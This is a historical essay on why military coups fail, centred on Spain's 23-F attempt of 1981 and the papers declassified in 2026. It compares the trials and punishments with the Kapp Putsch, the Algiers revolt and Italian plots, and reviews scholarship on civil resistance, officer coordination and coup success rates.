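The soft coup thus failed because Tejero, who had started it, refused Armada's plan. The party leaders never had to answer Armada, so nobody can know whether they would have refused him too. Three days earlier the Communist leader, Santiago Carrillo, had told Congress that a government of the left and the progressive part of the UCD was possible. Supporting such a coalition is very different from voting for a general at gunpoint, but the party leaders might have been more willing to talk to Armada than the plotters' reputation now suggests.

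Pinilla García argues that Tejero's refusal left Spain at its most dangerous point of the night. On his scale, the most likely outcomes were now a military junta under the king, at 9.3 points, and a lawful change of government. The scale leaves out how many troops each side had, and by one in the morning only Milans had a region in revolt. Tejero might still have started a massacre, but he was in a weak position to impose a junta. De Andrés quotes him telling an investigator months later that he would like someone to explain 23-F to him, because he did not understand it.

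### What the broadcast changed

The king recorded his television message at about 22:30. At 22:35 he sent all the captains general a written order to maintain the constitutional order, according to an unsigned chronicle among the declassified papers that Ara describes. The television message was not broadcast until after 01:00, at 01:12 according to Fernández Campo and at 01:20 or 01:25 according to Pinilla García. In it, the king said that he had ordered the civil authorities and the joint chiefs to take the necessary measures to uphold the constitution, and that the Crown could not tolerate any attempt to interrupt the democratic process by force.

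Historians disagree about the delay. Muñoz Bolaños believes the palace held the recording back for Armada, because Tejero would never have let Armada in after hearing the king defend the constitution. The historian Juan Francisco Fuentes rejects the idea that the king was being ambiguous. The timing gives Muñoz Bolaños some support, since the message went out within a quarter of an hour of Armada's admission of failure. But at half past twelve, when Armada's visit was still under way or had not begun, the palace told Juste that the message would go out as soon as possible. The soldiers at the television building had also caused delays earlier in the evening. The sequence is suspicious but does not prove that the palace waited on purpose.

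The captains general had made their decisions hours before the king's broadcast, so it cannot have stopped them from joining the coup. The king had been phoning them since early evening. The tanks near Zaragoza went back at half past nine, and his written order followed an hour later. He announced essentially the same order on television.

The broadcast made the king's position common knowledge. The written order had largely done this for the eleven commanders, but not for the colonels and captains under them, many of whom had heard that the king approved of the coup. Now a captain in Valencia could learn the truth without ringing the palace, and he knew that his men had heard it too. Juste, who had just lost Pardo Zancada's unit, had urged the palace to hurry, evidently because he thought the message would help him with his own officers.

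The broadcast also committed the king to opposing the coup. Eight minutes later he sent Milans orders to withdraw every unit he had moved and to tell Tejero to give up. He wrote that after this message he could no longer turn back and that any coup would be "against the king", and he swore that he would neither abdicate nor leave Spain. The rebels could now succeed only by removing the king, which Milans and Armada had never wanted.

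Juan Carlos could rely on the chain of command, which by then was mostly intact, and unlike de Gaulle in 1961, he told nobody to disobey.

Milans still took about three hours to comply. The king rang him again at four and said "this must end once and for all", according to the papers Catalan News reported on. By half past four Laína had told Elícegui that the troops had left the streets, and at six Milans issued a statement saying he had meant to serve Spain under the king's supreme command. Tejero held Congress until about midday on Tuesday, about eighteen hours after he entered it.

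It is hard to say how far the broadcast persuaded Milans, because news of Armada's failure reached the authorities within minutes of it. After that, nobody was going to form the government for which Milans was holding Valencia. Either the broadcast or Armada's failure might have been enough to make him back down, but he did not do so until after four, which suggests that neither convinced him quickly.

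The king has described the commanders differently over the years. He told the writer José Luis de Vilallonga that he had spoken to most of the captains general before his broadcast and had no reason to doubt their loyalty. Ara reports that in his recent memoirs the king says half of them favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. The second account fits Quintana Lacaci's note much better. It also gives the king more credit, because restraining generals who favoured the coup takes more influence than receiving assurances from loyal ones.

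### No general strike

Nobody called a general strike that night, although Spain had large unions and an experienced Communist Party. The king told Vilallonga that people from Comisiones Obreras, the union federation close to the Communists, rang him several times before the broadcast. They said they were burning their files and taking to the hills, and he told them not to, saying he had things under control. He is the only source for these calls, and his account favors him. But burning membership files would have been a sensible precaution for people who remembered what the army had done to union members after 1936.

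El País printed an edition supporting the constitution while the deputies were still captive. In its editorial, the paper asked Spaniards to show their wish to live together, but without calls for general strikes or mass gatherings that might add to the instability. It noted that the country's political leaders were still at the mercy of fanatics. The people who might have signed a strike call were also inside Congress. In Germany in 1920, the press chief had put the ministers' names to such a call.

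A strike might also have helped the plotters. Milans had justified his tanks as a way to keep order, and wavering generals such as Campano were looking for a reason to do more. Crowds in Zaragoza or Seville could have given them one. The evidence from the night shows commanders and officials deciding the outcome while most people, though they may well have been committed to freedom, stayed at home by their radios and televisions. The ministers who declassified the papers in 2026 nonetheless praised "the response of a citizenry committed to freedom" in their order, *Orden PJC/125/2026, de 24 de febrero*, in the Boletín Oficial del Estado.

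### The papers released in 2026

On 25 February 2026, the Spanish government published 153 declassified documents about the coup attempt on its website. Tejero died the same day, aged 93.

Reports seem to contradict each other on how complete the release is. Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono write that, according to the government, it represents about a quarter of the documentation located so far. The same article quotes the government's spokeswoman, Elma Saiz, as saying that it is "all the documentation" found in the ministries. Infobae's *El Gobierno desclasificará 153 unidades documentales del 23-F* adds that she meant everything found "so far".

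The order resolves part of the conflict. It lifts secrecy from any document, fact or object relating to the coup attempt, including papers that officials may find later. The 153 documents are therefore best understood as everything the ministries say they have found, and other records exist. The government has no authority over the courts' archives, and the full file of the Supreme Court trial remains closed. The figure of a quarter could be right if it counts records outside the ministries, but the article gives no breakdown, so it is safer not to rely on it. Some of the closed material is known from Muñoz Bolaños's copy of the court file.

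The papers support the view that the king tried to stop the coup once it had begun. They show him keeping Armada away from the palace at about seven and ordering Milans to stop. The warning that any coup would be against the king is not new, since Diario 16 published it in August 1981 as part of a statement by Fernández Campo, the palace secretary. Some of the released papers also draw on his notes, so the papers and his statement are not two independent sources.

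The plotters' own complaints are more persuasive. The first mistake listed in one unsigned document is that they left "the Bourbon" free and treated him as a gentleman. Its writer thought the king had defeated them, and had no reason to flatter him. In telephone calls that the Civil Guard intercepted, Tejero's wife said that everyone behind the coup had abandoned her husband, though she counted the king among its backers.

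CESID, Spain's intelligence service, found in an internal report that at least six of its members had known about the coup beforehand, planned support for it or helped to cover it up. Only one of them was convicted. According to the report, Major José Luis Cortina led the effort to play down the agents' involvement. A court acquitted him. Tejero said that Cortina had taken him to meet Armada. The report makes this claim more credible, because an intelligence service has little to gain from inventing disloyalty among its own officers. However, CESID may also have found it convenient to blame a small group.

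One of the papers is less favourable to the king. In February 1982, shortly before the trial, CESID reported suspicions that he had secretly met some of the main defendants, including Milans, to protect the Crown from damaging testimony. It did not report that anyone had witnessed such a meeting.

The papers contain no transcript of the king's conversations with the captains general, and almost nothing about his contacts with them before the written order at 22:35. This is the largest gap and the one that matters most for judging the king. Readers cannot check from the papers who wavered, what he said to each captain general, or whether half of them really wanted to join. The papers also give no details of how Armada drew up his list of ministers or which of the people on it knew.

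The papers also contain no record of the telephone calls from Congress, which Laína had ordered the government's representative at the telephone company to intercept. Alfonso Guerra, who became deputy prime minister in 1982, looked for the tapes and found none, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno desclasificará los documentos secretos del 23F*.

Historians responded cautiously to the release. Chueca told Orain that the documents had strengthened the main outlines of the accepted account, but that researchers would need time to study them before drawing conclusions. The Madrid newspapers *Abc* and *El Mundo*, however, both ran the headline "The king stopped the coup". Ara remarked with some disappointment that the documents did not require historians to revise any of the dominant accounts.

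## How the plotters were punished and what followed

Of the leaders, only the four French generals and the Spaniards Milans, Tejero and Armada spent five years or more in prison. No leader in Germany or Italy served a sentence. The table counts custody from the day of arrest, because the Spanish officers had spent two years in prison before their sentences became final.

| Attempt | Person | Charge and sentence | Time in custody | Afterwards |
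|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Kapp | High treason; no trial | About two months | Died in custody, 1922 |
| | Lüttwitz | High treason; no trial | None | Exile, then return with a pension |
| | Ehrhardt | High treason; no trial | None for the putsch | Founded a secret society that murdered politicians |
| | Jagow | High treason; five years' fortress detention | Accounts differ | Amnesty and a pension |
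| Italy, 1964 | De Lorenzo | No charge over the plan | None | Lost his army post in 1967; entered parliament in 1968 |
| France, 1961 | Challe, Zeller | Leading an insurrection; 15 years | Just over five years | Amnesty, 1968 |
| | Jouhaud | Death, later commuted | Nearly six years | Amnesty, 1968; career restored, 1982 |
| | Salan | Death in his absence, then life imprisonment | Six years | Amnesty, 1968; career restored, 1982 |
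| Italy, 1970 | Borghese | Arrest warrant; no trial | None | Died in Spain, 1974 |
| | 46 others | Political conspiracy; up to ten years, then acquittal on appeal | Months before trial, for some | Final acquittal, 1986 |
| Spain, 1978 | Tejero | Seven months and a day | Served before the verdict | Seized Congress in 1981 |
| Spain, 1981 | Milans | Military rebellion; 30 years | About ten years | Release on health grounds, 1991 |
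| | Tejero | Military rebellion; 30 years | Over 15 years | Parole, 1996 |
| | Armada | Conspiracy, six years; then rebellion, 30 years | Nearly eight years | Partial pardon, 1988 |

### Germany: one conviction

Chancellor Bauer reported Kapp, Lüttwitz, Ehrhardt and others to the prosecutors for high treason on 13 March 1920, the day they took Berlin. *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht* (Körner, 2023) describes how little came of it. In August a newly elected parliament passed an amnesty that left only the "originators and leaders" of the putsch open to prosecution, without defining either term. Of 705 cases against civilians, one ended in a conviction. Military authorities opened 775 cases and closed 486 of them, and 48 officers lost their posts.

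The main plotters had fled, so in December 1921 the Supreme Court in Leipzig tried three men who had joined Kapp in the Chancellery. Traugott von Jagow, a former Berlin police chief, had agreed to be his Prussian interior minister. Georg Wilhelm Schiele and Konrad von Wangenheim had only said they were willing to take office. Their lawyers argued that the treason law protected the imperial constitution of 1871, not the republican one of 1919. The judges answered that a successful revolution puts the state on a new foundation, which the existing law then protects. The lawyers also claimed that the accused had only wanted the elections that the constitution promised. Kapp contradicted this in a newspaper article from Sweden, writing that the aim had been to sweep away a "Jewish regime", but the court ignored the article.

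The court dropped the cases against Schiele and Wangenheim under the amnesty. It gave Jagow the minimum sentence of fortress detention, a milder form of custody than prison, on the grounds that he had acted from patriotism. Körner says that because of his health, Jagow never had to begin his sentence, but German History in Documents and Images says he was released after a few years. Both accounts agree that he did not serve the full term. He later won his pension in court.

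The trial revealed little about who had planned the putsch. General Erich Ludendorff, Germany's leading commander in the First World War, had met Ehrhardt's men at the Brandenburg Gate and later claimed he had been out for a walk. He appeared in Leipzig only as a witness. *A Fiasco* (1921), a Reuters report in the Thames Star, called the hearings a "skinsaving competition" among witnesses afraid of incriminating themselves. Neither side's lawyers pressed Ludendorff about the conspiracy.

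The army's leaders had protected the plotters from the start. Seeckt, who had refused to fight for the government, praised the Ehrhardt Brigade's discipline and promised Ehrhardt in writing that nobody would arrest him while he commanded it and led it out of Berlin. Schiffer, the vice-chancellor, let Lüttwitz resign with full pension rights and offered him money and a false passport. Noske, who had wanted to fight, lost his ministry because the unions blamed him for the army's politics. Seeckt became head of the army, so other generals could see that standing aside had been the better choice for a career.

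The government treated the workers of the Ruhr more harshly than the plotters. Their strike against Kapp had turned into an armed rising, and by 22 March a "Red Ruhr Army" of about 50,000 men controlled the industrial district. Some of them wanted a communist republic, and many refused to hand in their weapons when the unions ended the strike. After talks failed, the army and the Freikorps moved in in early April and killed more than 1,000 workers, many by summary execution. The units sent included the Loewenfeld naval brigade, which had supported the putsch. Courts gave many of the survivors long prison terms.

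The two risings differed. The Red Ruhr Army was still fighting after the lawful government had returned to Berlin, and it killed several hundred soldiers. Any government would have tried to disarm it, but that does not explain the executions, or why most of Ehrhardt's men could join the regular forces after the brigade was disbanded in May.

### France: special courts, and amnesties for the survivors

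De Gaulle used his emergency powers under Article 16 to set up a special court, the High Military Tribunal. It sentenced Challe and Zeller to 15 years within six weeks of the putsch. In July it sentenced Salan and Jouhaud to death in their absence. The authorities caught both in the spring of 1962, and the tribunal sentenced Jouhaud to death again. A month later it gave Salan, his superior, life imprisonment. De Gaulle was furious and abolished the tribunal. Executing Jouhaud after Salan had escaped death would have been hard to defend, and de Gaulle commuted his sentence in November.

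The army also punished whole units, disbanding the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, two other parachute regiments and the air force's parachute commandos. More than 200 officers lost their commands. Many of the soldiers in the disbanded units had only followed their officers, but de Gaulle had publicly told them not to.

Salan became leader of the OAS, which settlers and officers had founded in Madrid shortly before the putsch. The OAS bombed and shot opponents in Algeria and mainland France, killing perhaps 2,000 people, most of them Muslim Algerians. Roger Degueldre, a lieutenant from the disbanded Legion regiment, commanded its death squads. In August 1962 gunmen from an allied group nearly killed de Gaulle in his car at Petit-Clamart, outside Paris. Firing squads executed Degueldre and Jean Bastien-Thiry, who had led the Petit-Clamart attack, but none of the putsch's four leaders was executed.

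De Gaulle kept his Article 16 powers until 29 September 1961, although the revolt had collapsed in April. The powers allowed him to create courts and extend detention without parliament's consent. OAS violence gave him some reason to keep them, but the army no longer threatened his government. A 2008 constitutional amendment lets members of parliament ask the Constitutional Council, after 30 days of such powers, whether the emergency still exists. After 60 days the Council examines the question without a request.

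De Gaulle released the generals between 1966 and 1968. Salan was the last to leave prison, in June 1968. A few weeks earlier, during the student revolt, de Gaulle had flown to Germany to consult General Jacques Massu. Some writers think he agreed to the release in return for the army's support, though nobody has proved it. That July, Parliament passed a general amnesty for offences connected with Algeria. In 1982 President Mitterrand's Socialist government restored the careers and pension rights of eight surviving generals, including Salan and Jouhaud. Many Socialist deputies objected, and the government forced the law through without a vote.

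### Italy: fifteen years of proceedings

The first people convicted over the Piano Solo were the journalists who had revealed it. De Lorenzo sued Scalfari and Jannuzzi for libel, and in 1968 a court in Rome sentenced each of them to more than a year in prison. They avoided prison by winning seats in parliament as Socialists. De Lorenzo entered parliament in the same election for the monarchists. The government had already dismissed him as head of the army over the secret service's illegal files on politicians.

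Police made the first arrests in the Borghese case in March 1971, but the investigation soon stalled for lack of evidence and revived only when the secret service handed over part of its file in 1974. The trial began in 1977. The following year the court convicted 46 people of political conspiracy but rejected the more serious charge of armed insurrection. An appeal court cleared all 46 of conspiracy in 1984, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals in 1986. The secret service's former head, Vito Miceli, spent several months in custody, won a seat in parliament for the neo-fascists in 1976 and was acquitted in 1978.

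The judges had not seen all the secret service's evidence, but whatever the reason for the acquittals, they would have encouraged someone considering another coup attempt.

### Spain: a civilian court overrules the military judges

The court martial for 23-F opened in Madrid on 19 February 1982, with 32 military defendants and one civilian. On 3 June, the judges sentenced Milans and Tejero to the maximum of 30 years. They gave Armada six years because they treated him as a conspirator rather than a leader of the rebellion. They acquitted 11 of the 33 defendants (Moldes, 2026, *Tejero, Milans and Armada, the coup plotters confronted in the 23-F trial*).

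The judges also proposed that the government reduce both 30-year terms to 20. According to Ya's *Milans y Tejero renuncian a la conmutación de sus condenas*, the two men formally declined. The government refused the reduction anyway and decided to challenge the verdict, as *El Gobierno recurre contra algunas calificaciones de la sentencia del 23-F* reported. It could do so because a law passed in November 1980, three months before the coup, let prosecutors appeal from the highest military court to the civilian Supreme Court. Ministers could not appeal themselves but could order the military prosecutor to do so, according to *Los recursos ante el Tribunal Supremo* (1982), a newspaper guide to the appeals. Without this law, the military judges' verdict on their fellow officers would have been final.

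According to *No hubo en ningún caso mera conspiración, sino rebelión consumada* (1982), the prosecutor denied in his appeal that the plotters' motives had been altruistic or patriotic. He also argued that everyone who agrees on a common criminal aim is responsible for the crime, however small their part in carrying it out. This mattered most for Armada, who had led no troops and had gone to Congress claiming to want to free the hostages.

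On 22 April 1983 the Supreme Court raised Armada's sentence to 30 years. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spain's civilians harder on plotters than the military*, the court increased 12 of the 22 original sentences and convicted eight of the men whom the military judges had acquitted. The sentences of General Torres Rojas and Major Pardo Zancada rose from six years to 12. The president of the military court called the new sentences "very harsh" but said the army would obey the ruling.

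Most of the newly convicted men were Civil Guard lieutenants who had entered Congress with Tejero. The military court had acquitted them because they were obeying orders, and Tejero had demanded immunity for them in his surrender agreement. *El incidente con Gutiérrez Mellado no aumenta las penas* notes that the Supreme Court did not recognise the agreement, though its sentences were light. The lieutenants received one year each, except for one who received two because he had joined the raid without being asked. Even these short sentences mattered to any officer who might have to decide whether to refuse an order. If the acquittals for due obedience had stood, he would have learned that it was safest to obey, even when ordered to join a coup.

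Colonel Miguel Manchado, who had supplied Tejero with men, weapons and vehicles, complained that the Supreme Court had gone too far in reclassifying his offence from aiding the rebellion to joining it and raising his sentence from six years to eight. In the appeal recorded in the Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 379/1984* (1984), he argued that officers of the Brunete division had acted in the same way when they occupied television and radio buildings, and that nobody had prosecuted them. The prosecutor answered that their actions had differed in nature and motive. But the trial was limited in scope, and most of the Civil Guards who had taken part in the assault never faced a court. Ara's *If we condemn them all, we will be left without an army* (2026) takes its title from a remark attributed to the defence minister, Alberto Oliart.

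Only one civilian was convicted, Juan García Carrés, a former leader of Franco's official unions. He was sentenced to two years but did not go to prison. A journalist who attended the trial recalls in Ara's *Anatomy of a declassification* (2026) that the court case never established the role of other civilians, or of army leaders who were not tried.

Felipe González's Socialist government released most of the officers during the 1980s. Armada accepted the constitution and received a partial pardon for health reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Spain to Free Coup Officer* reported in December 1988 that he was one of two generals still in jail. Milans left prison in 1991 without renouncing the coup. Ara gives Tejero's time in prison as 13 years, but that figure leaves out his time in custody between his surrender and 1983.

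### Does leniency invite another attempt?

A light sentence could encourage another coup in two ways. It leaves the plotter free, and perhaps still in uniform, to try again. Other officers also learn from it that a failed coup brings little punishment. The first effect is much easier to trace.

Tejero is the clearest example. The court martial for Operation Galaxia freed him in May 1980, and nine months later he captured the cabinet and the deputies. Under Spanish military law, any prison sentence of more than three years meant dismissal from the service. A four-year sentence would have taken away his rank and probably kept him in prison on the day of the raid. Armada and Milans might have found someone else, but Tejero already had a plan and officers who would follow him.

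His partner in the Galaxia plot, Ricardo Sáenz de Ynestrillas, who had been sentenced to six months and a day, also tried again. Muñoz Bolaños recounts that in 1985 Ynestrillas planned to blow up the royal family, the government and the joint chiefs of staff at a parade in La Coruña and blame ETA, hoping that the army would step in. He and Major Ignacio Gasca Quintín visited Milans in prison to tell him, and Milans left the room without saying a word. Gasca was working for CESID, which told Ynestrillas in March that it knew everything. ETA murdered Ynestrillas the following year, so it is unknown whether the warning would have stopped him for good.

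Germany offers similar evidence. Ludendorff, whom nobody had charged in 1920, marched with Hitler in Munich in November 1923. Ehrhardt's followers formed the Organisation Consul, and in August 1921 its members murdered Matthias Erzberger, who had signed the 1918 armistice. Ludwig Ebermayer, who had prosecuted Jagow, complained that repeated amnesties had made the criminal law less of a deterrent. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *April 1924*, the Munich court cleared Ludendorff, gave Hitler five years' fortress detention and credited all the accused with a "purely patriotic spirit". Hitler was free by the end of 1924. The judges in Leipzig had also credited Jagow with patriotic motives, and the officers who tried Tejero in 1980 did the same for him.

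These men were all unusually committed, which weakens the case that leniency changed their minds. They might have plotted again even after five years in prison, and Hitler's attempt followed a French occupation and runaway inflation as well as a mild verdict. But leniency demonstrably left them able to act.

No new coup followed the French amnesties, but this is weak evidence against the claim, because they came after Algeria had become independent in 1962, when the generals no longer had a cause that a coup could serve. The worst violence came earlier, while Salan and Jouhaud were under sentence of death. They had little to gain from surrendering, so severity may have prolonged the conflict. French leniency mattered more in 1958, when the officers who had threatened Paris kept or improved their positions. Two of them, Salan and Jouhaud, rebelled again three years later. But they had been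 rewarded for succeeding, which encourages another attempt more than a mild punishment for failing does.

Spain after 1981 offers mixed evidence on whether harsher sentences deterred plotters. A group of colonels planned another coup for 27 October 1982, the day before a general election that the Socialists were expected to win. The lenient verdict of June had come only four months earlier, but the colonels belonged to a circle that had taken no part in 23-F and had its own political aims. CESID uncovered the plan, and in April 1984 a court martial sentenced three officers to 12 years and a day. The leader of Galaxia, which had also been uncovered before it began, had received only seven months. Yet Ynestrillas was plotting within a year of the new sentences. Good intelligence stopped both of these later plots, whatever sentences the plotters expected.

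Some Spanish newspapers feared the opposite danger in 1983, that the Supreme Court's severity would provoke officers who had been keeping quiet. Muñoz Bolaños records two later cases, the La Coruña plan, which CESID knew about from the inside, and that of Colonel Carlos de Meer. De Meer travelled to Libya without permission in January 1986 to ask its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, for money for a newspaper and a far-right party. A court martial acquitted him of preparing a coup with Libyan help, but a higher military court sentenced him to six months in prison. No troops took to the streets in either case, so the newspapers' fear looks exaggerated. Statistical research is little help in judging whether convicted officers in a democracy try again, because it has mostly examined how autocrats purge their governments after surviving a coup.

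### Purges, reform and the loss of a cause

Punishing plotters and removing officers who might join them are separate policies. After the Kapp Putsch, Prussia dismissed provincial officials who had cooperated with Kapp, but the army kept most of the officers who had sympathised with the putsch. The republic still had less control over the army's leaders than over anyone else. France disbanded the regiments that had taken Algiers, so a future plotter could not have used them, however soon the generals left prison.

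In Spain the trial partly served as a purge, because it removed the leading members of several groups of plotters at once. Muñoz Bolaños thinks their refusal to take responsibility in court also badly damaged their reputation in the army. Milans insulted Armada from the next seat, and Tejero told the court of his "deepest contempt" for the cowardice and betrayal of Armada and other commanders. An officer who watched them would have had good reason to distrust the next general who claimed to speak for the king.

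The Socialist government then reformed the army. Armada had wanted the joint chiefs to announce that they were taking power, but a 1984 law made them advisers to the defence minister. The government also shrank the army and reduced the number of mainland regional commands, whose commanders had wavered on 23 February. These reforms would have made another 23-F harder even if Tejero had been free. Because they took effect while the plotters were serving long sentences, it is difficult to credit either the reforms or the sentences alone with ending the plots.

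Italy convicted no one, but in 1977 parliament abolished the SID intelligence service, split its work between two new services and set up a parliamentary committee to oversee them.

### What the plotters got despite failing

Lüttwitz had demanded early elections, and Germany held them on 6 June 1920. The Social Democrats and the liberal Democratic Party lost about half the votes they had won in January 1919, while the nationalist right and the Independent Social Democrats on the left gained. The parties that had founded the republic lost their majority and never recovered it. The putsch was one of several causes, as voters were also angry about the peace treaty and the economy. But the Ruhr killings gave workers a strong reason to leave the Social Democrats, whose call to strike they had just answered.

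The French generals brought about the opposite of what they wanted. The Evian talks opened four weeks after the putsch, and Algeria became independent 14 months after it. The putsch also strengthened de Gaulle, and after the shooting at Petit-Clamart he won a referendum to have future presidents elected directly.

Spain's case is the most disputed. In July 1982 parliament passed the LOAPA, a law that limited the powers of the regions. An editorial in Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, calls it the "offspring" of the coup. Muñoz Bolaños describes it as part of a conservative turn after 23 February, and says this turn persuaded some of Armada's military supporters to stop plotting. Reducing regional powers had been one of Armada's aims, and the government and the Socialists agreed on the law's principles within months of the coup, so fear of the army probably played some part.

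However, Suárez's party had decided in January 1980, more than a year before the coup, to slow the transfer of powers to most regions. Muñoz Bolaños's other example of the conservative turn, Spain's entry into NATO, is an even weaker one, because Calvo Sotelo had announced it to parliament five days before the coup. The coup probably hastened the LOAPA and made the Socialists more willing to support it. In August 1983, four months after the Supreme Court sentenced Armada to 30 years, the Constitutional Court struck down the law's central provisions.

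## How scholars have explained the failures: mass noncooperation or elite defection

In the 1960s, writers on coups paid most attention to the plotters' skill. D. J. Goodspeed's *The Conspirators* (1962) and Edward Luttwak's handbook (1968) studied how plotters prepare, what they seize first and how they keep the government from reacting. Some plotters did make serious mistakes. Kapp let the ministers escape from Berlin, and Challe did not jam the broadcasts that reached his conscripts. Spain is harder to explain this way. In 1981 Tejero captured the cabinet and the deputies within minutes, which Ehrhardt had failed to do in 1920, and the coup still collapsed within a day.

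Plotters can also look incompetent because other people are quietly refusing to help them. Martin, who has written on nonviolent resistance, argues this about the Soviet coup of August 1991, which the press at the time called inept. Television staff pretended that they couldn't cut footage the plotters wanted removed, and tanks got lost in Moscow, perhaps on purpose. The order of events sometimes shows whether incompetence or refusal was responsible. If Kern's story is true, Kapp's men forgot to send out their proclamation before any typesetter had gone on strike, so the mistake was their own. On Monday, however, the strike kept Kapp's orders from getting beyond the government quarter.

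### Civil resistance as the explanation

Roberts (1975), in *Civil Resistance to Military Coups*, treated the Kapp Putsch and the Algiers revolt as the model cases of nonviolent resistance. He thought Kapp and Challe shared a "common delusion" that everyone would follow once they had put themselves forward. The plotters lost heart when people did not follow and their own military support fell away. In such cases, he wrote, "even token civilian opposition can have a disproportionate effect" (quoted in Zunes 2017, *Civil Resistance Against Coups*). This claim is fairly modest, because token opposition may defeat plotters who are already in trouble but would hardly stop a coup that most of the army had joined.

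Martin also draws four specific conclusions from Roberts's article. Civilians can influence soldiers, especially conscripts. Resisters need to agree on which government is legitimate, but they don't need a common ideology. Governments can use nonviolent action to save themselves. Soldiers can use it too, even against violent opponents. The German and French cases illustrate all four. For instance, German communists and Christian trade unionists joined the same strike, and de Gaulle asked conscripts to disobey their officers.

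Counting soldiers as nonviolent resisters makes the two main explanations harder to compare, because the same people can then be counted as evidence for both. The pilots who flew their aircraft out of Algeria resisted without violence, and so, in a sense, did a general who kept his division in barracks. If the general counts as a civil resister, civil resistance explains nearly every failed coup by definition. It is more useful to limit the term mass noncooperation to large numbers of people who did not hold high command, and to examine separately what the generals did.

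Martin found that the Soviet coup confirmed all of Roberts's conclusions. But those conclusions are about what resistance can do, and a failed coup with large crowds was likely to include examples of it. Martin also reports that only a tiny fraction of the population took any action and that the general strike never got going.

Roberts had suggested that preparing the public might deter plotters. Gene Sharp and Bruce Jenkins developed this idea in *The Anti-Coup* (2003), which added the Soviet coup to the German and French ones. They argued that plotters who seize government buildings do not yet control the state, because they still need people to accept them as legitimate and to work for them. They therefore advised officials to keep applying the previous government's laws, and everyone else to avoid violence and deny the plotters information, supplies and publicity. This advice assumes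 that the public can make the difference, but the three cases cannot show that it did, since all three coups failed and senior commanders held back in each.

Zunes similarly objects that Sharp and Jenkins did not compare their cases with any in which resistance failed. He studied twelve cases, recording who resisted, how many took part, how well they planned and how much repression they faced. Coups collapsed in the face of resistance in six cases, including France in 1961 and Argentina in 1987, but succeeded despite it in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012. In the other four, soldiers removed a dictator during a popular uprising, so these cases provide little evidence about how a democracy survives a coup. Zunes concluded that civil resistance appeared to be "by far the most critical factor" in the collapse of coups.

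Zunes's strongest case is probably Bolivia. After General Alberto Natusch Busch seized power in November 1979, close to a million people, nearly a fifth of the population, took part in the resistance, and he resigned after 16 days. France is weaker evidence than Zunes suggests. He writes that de Gaulle "immediately" called on the nation to resist, but de Gaulle spoke almost two days after the revolt began. A reader who doesn't know about the delay could easily think the appeal caused Challe's earlier setbacks.

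Zunes left Germany in 1920 and Spain in 1981 out of his twelve cases. He accepts that politicians, soldiers and foreign governments reversed some of the omitted coups with little public help. His sample is therefore weighted towards coups that met visible civil resistance, and it can't show how often coups fail without such resistance.

### Singh's case for the officers

Naunihal Singh treated a coup as a coordination game among soldiers. He distinguished between coups led from the top, middle and bottom of the army, because plotters at each level have different means of persuading the rest. In his statistics, coups from the lower ranks were much more likely to fail. According to The Strategy Bridge, he took this as evidence for his theory, since a sergeant finds it harder than a general to convince the army that he will win.

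The same result fits the theories Singh rejected. Sergeants would also lose more often if coups were battles, because they usually control fewer weapons than generals, or if coups were elections, because they have less standing among officers. In the European cases, Lüttwitz, Milans and Armada failed even though all three were senior serving generals. Challe had retired, so he had a senior general's reputation without the authority.

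Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed Singh's book for The Strategy Bridge, questions how much control of information explains. Singh thought a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters spread so much confusion that senior officers did not oppose them. But it collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than the plotters' message. She also suggests that such a message may be convincing only if soldiers or the public already regard the government as illegitimate. If she is right, public opinion affects the officers' coordination game before it starts.

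Singh chose the Soviet coup of 1991 as a hard test for his theory because, in Rabinowitz's summary, all the high-level officers supported it and it still failed. Martin disputes that they all supported it. He says that the air force in particular wanted no part in an attack on citizens, some generals disappeared from view and many officers waited to see who would win. If the high command was as divided as Martin describes, the coup's failure is much less surprising, and it is weaker evidence both for Singh's theory and for the view that civilians defeated a united army.

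### How often coups succeed

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in the preprint *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use a dataset from the Cline Center, a research institute, that covers about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They count the years in which each country had at least one coup attempt, so several attempts in one country in the same year count once. A coup succeeded in 376 of these 839 country-years, or 45 per cent. Attempts have become somewhat rarer in recent decades, but the success rate has stayed fairly stable.

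They also divide the attempts by how the dataset describes them, treating "popular" coups as having wide participation and "conspiratorial" ones as having very little.

| Description of the attempt | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 55% |
| Popular | 11 | 71 | 87% |

In the popular coups, the public supported the plotters, and some people may have joined because the coup was already winning. The figure for these coups therefore doesn't establish that the public decides the outcome. The table doesn't record how many people resisted.

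It is suspicious that none of the coups labelled conspiracies succeeded. Many successful coups begin with a small secret group, so researchers probably used that label mainly for plots that the authorities stopped early. Leaving out these cases raises the overall success rate from 45 to 59 per cent, so the claim that about half of all coups succeed depends heavily on how many failed plots researchers count.

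Research on popular mobilisation and coups does not fill the gap either. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) studied whether countries become more or less democratic after a coup attempt. They found that democratic change is more likely when a coup coincides with large-scale popular mobilisation. Without mobilisation, successful coups tend to lead to more autocratic rule, while failed coups have no such systematic effect.

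None of this shows whether crowds make coups fail. The crowds were often already protesting against the ruler whom the plotters then removed, as in Egypt in 2011. Dahl and Gleditsch cite several studies that found coups are more likely during popular mobilisation. A simple comparison of coups with and without crowds would therefore group people who resisted the coup with people whose protests had encouraged the plotters. Only 13 per cent of the coups in their data took place in the same calendar year as popular mobilisation of any kind.

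### Plotters who choose their moment

Capozza (2026), in the working paper *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate stays near one half because plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In a simplified calculation, if success is worth *G* to a plotter and failure would cost him *L*, he breaks even when his chance of success is *L*/(*G* + *L*). When *G* and *L* are equal, he acts once his chance reaches one half. If the government becomes stronger, he has to wait longer for such a chance and may never get one. There are then fewer coups, but those that take place still succeed about half the time.

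On this account, the success rate reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, so a failure rate of about one half reveals almost nothing about how well armies or citizens defend their governments. Fewer attempts would be a better sign of a strong defence, though the number of attempts can also fall because power has become less attractive.

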